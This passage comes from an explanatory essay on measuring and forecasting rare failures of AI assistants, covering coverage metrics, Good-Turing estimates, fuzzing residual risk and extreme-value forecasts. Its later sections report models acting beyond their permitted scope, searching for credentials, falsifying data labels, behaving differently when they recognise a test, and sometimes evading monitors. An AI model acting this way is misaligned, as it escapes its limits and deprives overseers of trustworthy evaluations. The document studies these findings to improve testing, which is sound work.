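- the share of regions in an embedding space that the tests visited (an embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers)
- the number of distinct failure modes that the tests found, or the share of a known list
- the share of real conversations that resemble something tested

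Only the last depends on what people write to the assistant. Suppose conversations about taking two medicines fall into six types, with invented shares.

| What the user does after the warning | Share of real conversations | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, claiming medical expertise | 1% | Yes |
| Objects, citing personal experience | 2% | Yes |
| Objects, citing something read online | 2% | Yes |
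| Asks one follow-up question | 45% | No |
| Pastes in a longer list of medicines | 30% | No |
| Explains that the medicines are for a child | 20% | No |

The tests include all three kinds of objection in the tester's taxonomy, so taxonomy coverage is 100%. The embedding groups conversations mainly by medicine, and the tests mention every group of medicines, so they also cover 100% of its regions. They reproduce all three ways in which users have reported the assistant giving in. But only 5% of real conversations are of a tested type. These tests will not reveal whether the assistant drops its warning when the user mentions a child.

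Nobody has a complete list of failure modes, so a tester can only compare the results with known failures. This comparison can't show that the tester has found every failure mode and therefore doesn't need to worry about the other 95%.

A coverage claim should also state how many conversations of each type were tested. After one safe conversation of a given type, the 95% upper confidence bound on that type's failure rate is 95%, and after five, all safe, it is still 45%.

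### Coverage in vehicle testing

Vehicle engineers often describe a scenario by a few parameters, such as the weather, the type of road and the speed of the car ahead. Five parameters with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, so an engineer can report 100% pairwise coverage after running 1.6% of the combinations. Those 16 tests include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three values, and could easily miss a failure that occurs only when rain, a bend and a slow car ahead are combined.

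Engineers also list the conditions the vehicle is designed for, such as motorways in daylight without snow, and check that they have tested each one. A developer could write a similar list of languages, topics and conversation lengths for an assistant. However, users can write whatever they like, so the developer cannot keep conversations within the list the way an operator can keep a car off snowy roads.

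For numerical parameters, Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how well the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. If the car ahead can brake at anything from 0 to 8 metres per second squared and the engineers have tested 0, 2 and 8, the largest gap runs from 2 to 8 and the dispersion is 3. Dispersion is hard to compute with many parameters, so engineers can place a grid over the space and calculate

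coverage = 1 − (average of min(d, δ)) / δ,

where δ is the grid spacing and d is the distance from a grid point to the nearest test. With grid points at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the three tests score 60%. With grid points only at 0 and 8, the same tests score 100%.

Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space, where the regions are usually boxes that start at one corner. Two-thirds of the braking tests lie in the lowest quarter of the range, so the star discrepancy is 0.42. Subtracting it from 1 gives a coverage of 58%.

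Neither measure accounts for how rarely drivers brake hard. Corso and colleagues suggest using such measures when failures are extremely improbable or engineers have no probability model. Engineers can also apply them to the positions and speeds in a simulation. Many combinations of position and speed may be impossible to reach, which keeps coverage low however long the test runs. One proposed rule is therefore to stop when further tests hardly raise coverage, though this would also end a search that is stuck.

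Conversations have no equally natural measure of distance. Adding "not" to a message can reverse its meaning while barely changing its embedding. A developer can also infer little about similar conversations from one safe result, as Angell and colleagues showed with reworded requests. The tester must decide how to compare conversations of different lengths, and whether two ten-turn conversations are close if they differ only in the turn where the assistant gives in.

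The choice of embedding also changes the answer. In *PROBELLM*, the tree search over single questions, Huang and colleagues note that embeddings of the questions alone tend to group failures by topic and mix different kinds of error, so they embed each question together with a description of what the model got wrong. This works for sorting failures, but a tester cannot use it to place conversations that have not failed.

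### The Good-Turing estimate

A tester can estimate how many real conversations belong to unseen types without knowing what those types are. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came from his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre.

The tester draws n conversations at random from real use, sorts them into types, and counts the types that appear exactly once, called singletons. With f₁ singletons, the estimate is

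share of conversations that belong to unseen types ≈ f₁ / n.

If 24 types appear exactly once in 2,000 random conversations, about 24/2,000, or 1.2%, of all conversations belong to types not yet seen.

To see why, set aside one of the 2,000 conversations and check whether its type appears among the other 1,999. It is new only if its type is a singleton. This happens for 24 of the 2,000, so the next random conversation should have about a 1.2% chance of being new. More formally, a type with probability p appears exactly once with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

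Σ p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected total probability of the types missing from a sample of n − 1 conversations.

The estimate has its own sampling error. If ten other types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the standard error at √(24 + 2 × 10) / 2,000, or about 0.3 percentage points. Estimates from small samples are much less reliable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimate is 20%, close to the true value of 21%. One singleton more or fewer would have made the estimate 27% or 13%.

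The unseen 1.2% could consist of 12 types with a probability of 0.1% each or 12,000 types with a probability of one in a million each. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, therefore distinguishes the share of types seen from the combined probability of those types. Biologists have discovered only about 14% of an estimated 8.7 million species on Earth, but someone who knew that 14% might still recognise most of the animals they met.

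The result also depends on how finely the tester divides conversations into types. If each exact wording is a type, nearly all 2,000 conversations will be singletons and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the only types are "about medicines" and "other", the estimate will be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to text from language models, notes that counting paraphrases as separate types inflates the estimate.

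*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. It measures the share of the data in states with few examples. Defining a state by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78 and increased the share. With a still finer definition, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The paper presents its method as Good-Turing, but the reported results use observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero.

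A Good-Turing estimate gives the share of conversations that belong to unseen types, not the share that fail. Unseen types may be harmless, and the assistant may fail in a type the tester has already seen. If none of the 2,000 conversations failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, one-eighth of the Good-Turing estimate.

### When a search chose the conversations

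The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every conversation is an independent draw from the same distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Suppose a search runs 2,000 conversations that repeat the same ten kinds of objection many times each. No kind appears exactly once, so the formula gives an unseen share of zero, even if those ten kinds make up only 5% of real conversations. A search that rewards novelty might instead produce 2,000 kinds once each, and the formula would give an unseen share of 100%.

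Researchers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer draws all its inputs from one fixed distribution. A greybox fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and alters the saved inputs to make new ones. Residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far. The discovery probability, the chance that the next input reaches anything new, is an upper bound on residual risk.

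In an early study, Böhme ran a greybox fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias, which shrank as the fuzzer generated more inputs. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who trusted them might stop a test that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk.

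*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) traces the error to the growing collection of saved inputs, since each addition changes the distribution of the next inputs. The same would happen in a search over conversations. Suppose 10,000 conversations have produced one singleton, and the search then finds that changing the subject leads to new behaviour in one conversation in ten. After ten more conversations and one new behaviour, there are two singletons in 10,010 conversations, so the formula gives 0.02%. The actual chance that the next conversation shows new behaviour is about 10%, which is 500 times the estimate.

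*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared three corrections in 24-hour greybox tests of eight programs. The errors in the table are geometric means.

| Correction | Method | Average error in the discovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Count only singletons found since the fuzzer last saved an input | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | Make a separate estimate for each saved input, then average them by how often the fuzzer uses each input | About 70 times too high |
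| Dependency-aware Mean Local | As Mean Local, but count new pieces of code that appear together as one | About 33 times too high |

The last correction is for runs that reach many new pieces of code at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth run of a program raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The correction instead counts the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100. With blackbox fuzzing, this change reduced the median error to about a fifth. A transcript can likewise introduce a new topic, a new tone and a new tool at once, so a tester who counts such features should count the transcripts that contain at least one singleton.

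An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but an estimate that is off by a factor of 33 is still too inaccurate for a precise stopping rule. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead shuffle the inputs within short stretches of a test, where the distribution changes little, and fit a trend to the resulting estimates. On four of five programs, their predictions of how fast the fuzzer would reach new code had at most a tenth of the error of an existing method.

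All of these corrections estimate what the fuzzer's next input will do. Even a perfect version for conversations would estimate only the chance that the search's next conversation is new, not the share of real conversations that the tests have missed. To estimate that share, the tester needs a random sample of real conversations. If 25 out of 500 belong to a tested type, the tests cover about 5% of real conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%, and miss the rest.

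### Coverage claims about language models

*AutoPI* (2026) tests AI agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It tries every technique in a published taxonomy and reports "technique coverage", the share of techniques for which at least one attack succeeded. This figure is easy to check against the taxonomy, and successful variants of the same technique count only once. But if an agent resisted every attack, coverage would be 0%, however thorough the test. Technique coverage measures how many kinds of attack work, so testers should separately report the share of techniques they tried.

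*AutoRedClaw* (2026) counts combinations of risk category and attack strategy. The count keeps rising as the method generates more samples, which the paper presents as evidence of diversity. But a cumulative count can never fall, so it would probably rise somewhat even if the method mostly repeated itself.

*PROBELLM* makes claims about both embedding regions and failure modes. To reach new topics, it groups the questions tried so far by their embeddings, shows the question-writing model an example from each group, and asks it for something different. This spreads the questions out but doesn't take into account what users ask.

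Huang and colleagues count failure modes with a program that groups similar failures. Models with higher error rates had more groups, and they treat the number of groups as a sign of how varied the failures are. In the four models for which they give group sizes, however, the average group held between 10.6 and 13.6 failures, whether the model had 10 groups or 19. The number of groups may therefore largely reflect the number of failures. The program also left 32% to 51% of failures ungrouped in five models. The count omits these failures, which could include rare ones that the search reached only once.

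Better coverage of categories can make the data less representative of ordinary use. *StepSafe* (2026) adds 512 deliberately provoked unsafe trajectories to the data for training a system that intervenes when an agent acts unsafely. The share of reporting faults among the unsafe examples rose by a factor of 7.9, and the share of violations driven by the user's request fell. The extra examples help with training on rare faults, but researchers can't use the combined data to estimate how common each fault is.

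### Wording that others can check

A coverage claim needs four details before another person can check it.

| Detail | Too vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Scenarios" | Types defined by the group of medicines and the user's reaction to the warning, with written sorting rules |
| Distribution | "Real-world use" | All logged conversations in which the assistant gave a drug-interaction warning |
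| Sampling rule | "Extensive testing" | 2,000 conversations drawn at random, with the number fixed in advance |
| Date | None | Conversations from 1 to 14 November 2026, with the assistant's version number |

With those details, the developer could write: "Of 2,000 conversations drawn at random from our November logs, 24 were each the only example of their type. We estimate that 1.2% of conversations with a warning in that period belonged to types missing from our sample." Someone with access to the logs could draw another sample and sort it by the same rules.

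A claim based on a search needs different wording, such as "In our search between 1 and 14 November, we tried all 40 techniques in version 2 of the taxonomy at least 50 times each, and 12 succeeded at least once." The unit is a technique, the distribution is whatever the search generated, and the sampling rule is the search method and its budget. The developer should add that the search determined which conversations were included, so neither 40 out of 40 nor 12 out of 40 estimates a share of real use.

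The date matters even if the developer never changes the assistant. A newly approved medicine or a popular video about drug interactions can introduce types of conversation that did not exist when the tester drew the sample.

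## From tested conversations to deployed use

Before a release, a developer may have a few thousand test conversations and want to predict failures in the millions that follow. Without further assumptions, the test supports only a loose upper bound on the failure rate. A more precise forecast from the same conversations requires an assumption about failures too rare to appear in the test.

### Forecasting the worst query

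*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This number is informative even if every sampled reply was safe, because a query that fails once in 1,000 attempts is more dangerous than one that fails once in a billion. For the medical assistant, a query could be a transcript up to the user's latest objection, and its elicitation probability would be the chance that the next reply withdraws the warning.

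The forecast uses only the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose the highest is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved with ten times as many queries, and the method assumes it will halve again with every further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
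| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

Formally, a query with elicitation probability p gets the score ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a higher score, the assumption is that, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to the score that only one query in n exceeds. That score is their forecast for the worst of n queries.

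The assumption comes from extreme value theory. The highest values of large samples tend towards one of three families of curves, much as averages tend towards a bell curve. The method assumes the Gumbel family, in which each fixed step up in score removes the same fraction of the remaining queries. The theory does not establish how large a sample must be before this holds, or whether elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. The main evidence that they do is that the method's forecasts are often accurate.

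The failure probability is the average elicitation probability over all queries, not the elicitation probability of the worst one. In the invented example, that average would be about six in a million, and about 99% of it would come from the most dangerous 0.1% of queries. A test of 1,000 queries would contain about one of these, so a forecast of the failure probability would depend almost entirely on the extended part of the line.

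### How far off the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for harmful information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that the tested model would write one fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it, without sampling any replies. This takes little compute but ignores every other harmful reply.

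A second experiment varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The researchers used 100,000 different system prompts and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to answer multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown.

The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors are geometric means, so "50 times" means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

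| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen keyword probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 20 times | 330 times |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

For the harmful sentence, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. Given the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

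A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the replies contained a substance's key word. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but they covered at most 10,000 queries. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

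None of the experiments reached a million queries. The largest covered 500,000, which the researchers drew with repeats from the original 100,000, so it could not contain any query too rare to appear in that pool.

### A kind of conversation missing from the test

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses why these forecasts go wrong. Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make a forecast based on ten scores too high. If the true relationship in the tail curves away from the straight line, the forecast can also be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the curve.

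A kind of query missing from the test makes the forecast too low. Suppose one conversation in 30,000 involves a parent who asks about a child's medicines, and the assistant withdraws its warning in nine out of ten of them. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 97% chance of containing none. Even a line that fits the tested conversations well then leaves out these failures. They add 0.00003 to the failure probability, three times the medical assistant's assumed rate of 0.00001.

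This kind of underestimate also occurs with real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of this probability for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was about 60 times too low.

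They argue that no forecasting method can solve this if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They therefore train the model so that its highest scores follow a line. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Without one, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs large sets of scored inputs, and the researchers tested it only on the kinds of input used in training.

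### New wordings and new topics

A forecast also depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, and these can change sharply with the wording of a request. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, the language model Grok-3 wrote 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in total. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

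Direct sampling on 100 of the requests supports the pattern. With 100 replies to each original wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests. With the worst rewording of each request, that share rose to 61%. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%. But some rewordings also softened the request, so part of the increase may come from a change in meaning. One published example omits the original's explicit mention of violence.

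The failure estimate for a single wording of a request can be far from the request's failure rate in use. For one request, Phi-4's estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹². If users chose among that request's 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one alone would make the average failure probability at least 0.00006, about 12 million times the original estimate. A developer who wants the rate for a request should therefore sample many wordings before trying to make any one estimate more precise.

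Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to make forecasts. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to a test set and 70% to a set that stood for later use. If F(t) is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most t, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the test queries have a failure probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries does too. The forecasts closely matched the results on the second set.

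This method fits no curve to the tail, so it avoids the Gumbel assumption but cannot forecast anything worse than the worst test query. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds a threshold, F is 1 and the forecast chance of exceeding it is zero for any number of new queries. Yet even if the test queries were independent, up to 0.13% of all queries could exceed the threshold by the rule of three. The chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it could therefore be as high as 73%.

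The random split also made the task easier than forecasting for new topics. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that all of them land in the second set is about one in 7,500, so almost every request in the second set also had rewordings in the test set. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already tested. A test for unseen topics would keep all 25 rewordings of a request on the same side of the split.

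### Changes that no sampling formula repairs

Both forecasting methods assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, but they note that attackers may adapt and people may use models in new settings. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the later prompts from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases if the number of queries is large enough.

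In the medical assistant example, such a change could be small. The forecast of 0.00001 assumes that one warned user in 100 keeps objecting. If a popular video about overcautious doctors raised this to four in 100, only 0.03% of all conversations would change, but the failure rate would quadruple. The developer could correct the forecast with importance weights if they knew the new share, but the test can't provide it.

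Longer conversations have a similar effect. At the hazard of 1.2% per objection assumed earlier, raising the number of objections from nine to 20 would double the chance that the assistant gives in, to 21%. A test that stops at the tenth turn provides no evidence about the hazard after that. If the test also defines failure as a withdrawal within ten turns, the forecast will exclude later withdrawals.

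New instructions can change a model's behaviour even when the model and its users stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with tasks designed to invite mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of them, but in only 8.0% with added instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks where internet access appeared to be available by accident. The model acted outside its permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A developer who removes a sentence from a system prompt may therefore invalidate a forecast. Adding a tool can do the same by allowing actions that were not possible in the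 test.

Model updates limit how long a forecast stays relevant. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days later. An update can also lower the overall failure rate while making one kind of failure more common. In a simulation of internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for searching for login credentials.

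### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI looked for signs of this in the same coding simulation, which used 54,218 real tasks from its staff. For each task, the researchers kept the earlier conversation, had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn, and used another language model to imitate the tools. Starting from real conversations means no simulated users are needed, but the simulation ends before anyone responds to the new turn.

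GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so the difference may not come entirely from the simulation. OpenAI also measured reasoning about how the work would be graded or monitored, and found almost identical rates in real use and in simulation.

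In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). The reduction was about 57% among tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Test awareness that appeared in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model could recognise a test without its reasoning showing it.

Awareness was much more common in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. It appeared in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. In one task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Because awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

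A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, but a model may also take a harmful action because it believes nothing is real, in which case the test overstates the danger. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but the institute could not yet determine how much this affected the model's actions.

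When failures are rare, the overall share of recognised tests can be misleading. Suppose the medical assistant recognises only one test conversation in 10,000, but recognises every one in which the user objects nine times, because few real patients object that often. If it then always keeps its warning, the measured failure rate is zero. Weighting the results can't recover the true rate, because the assistant's replies in those tests follow a different distribution from its replies in use.

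### Comparing the simulator with the road

Vehicle engineers can measure parts of the gap between simulation and reality by running the same manoeuvre on a test track and in the simulator, then comparing braking distances, sensor readings and the closest approach to an obstacle. Suppose a car stops 1.8 metres from a dummy on the track and 2.3 metres from it in simulation. The simulator then overstates the clearance by half a metre for that manoeuvre, and engineers should treat simulated near misses of less than half a metre as possible collisions. Collisions are too rare on real roads for a quick comparison, so engineers can also compare more common events, such as hard braking.

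Engineers also replay recorded drives with new software. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded driver behind the car does not react, so the replay becomes less realistic the further the car departs from the recording. Replaying logged conversations has the same problem once the assistant gives a different answer.

A developer can compare simulated and real conversations in similar ways. Warnings, first objections and replies that play down an interaction are more common than withdrawn warnings, so a modest sample can show whether their rates match. OpenAI checked its coding simulation more generally by giving GPT-5.6 Sol each original trajectory beside the simulated one and having it pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had been guessing. This is encouraging for ordinary tasks, but a simulation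 can look real on average and still be wrong in the conversations that lead to rare failures.

Driving software may respond differently to artificial images than to camera images, which is one reason engineers test on tracks. The software does not reason about whether somebody is testing it, so an error measured on a track is likely to apply on similar roads. A realistic test is weaker evidence of how a language model will behave in deployed use if the model can distinguish the test from real conversations.

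### Forty failures against a forecast of ten

Developers can check the forecast directly by monitoring the model after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could reveal rising risk before any failure occurs. Developers can also count failures, but the count is a minimum because monitoring can miss some. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but found that the model can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

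Suppose the developer of the medical assistant forecast a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. After release, reviewers confirm 40 failures in one million logged conversations, compared with the 10 expected from the forecast. If conversations are independent and the forecast is right, the chance of at least 40 failures is less than one in a trillion. The observed rate is 4 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 5.4 in 100,000. The forecast was too low for these users, this version of the assistant and this period.

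The first step is to check whether the 40 failures were independent. If they came from 12 people who kept repeating conversations that had produced a failure, the number of independent events would be closer to 12, which is not surprising when 10 were expected. The service would still have withdrawn 40 warnings, but the count would be weaker evidence about what other users will experience.

The result also doesn't refute a forecast with a realistic margin of error. A factor of four is smaller than the typical error in most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts for harmful sentences. If the developer had predicted a rate between one in a million and one in 10,000, 40 failures would be well within that range.

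The total also doesn't show what went wrong. The forecast assumed that a million conversations would include 100 persistent objectors and that the assistant would give in to 10 of them. At least three different situations would produce 40 failures.

| | Forecast | More users object | Test missed a failure mode | Assistant gives in more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent objectors | 100 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
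| Failures among them | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Other failures | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total failures | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If more users object, the test measured the assistant correctly, but the developer has to update the share of objecting users in the user model. If the other failures all involve parents asking about a child's medicines, the developer has to add conversations like these to the test. If the assistant gives in to 40% of persistent objectors instead of 10%, the cause could be an update, a changed system prompt, more persuasive users, or an assistant that had recognised the test. Rerunning the logged conversations up to the final objection, with the original version and instructions, would help distinguish these explanations.

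Agreement with the forecast can also be misleading. If monitoring caught only a quarter of the same 40 failures, the count would be 10, matching the forecast. A service with 25 to 40 million health conversations a day would log a million conversations in less than an hour, so finding and confirming the failures would take longer than collecting the conversations.
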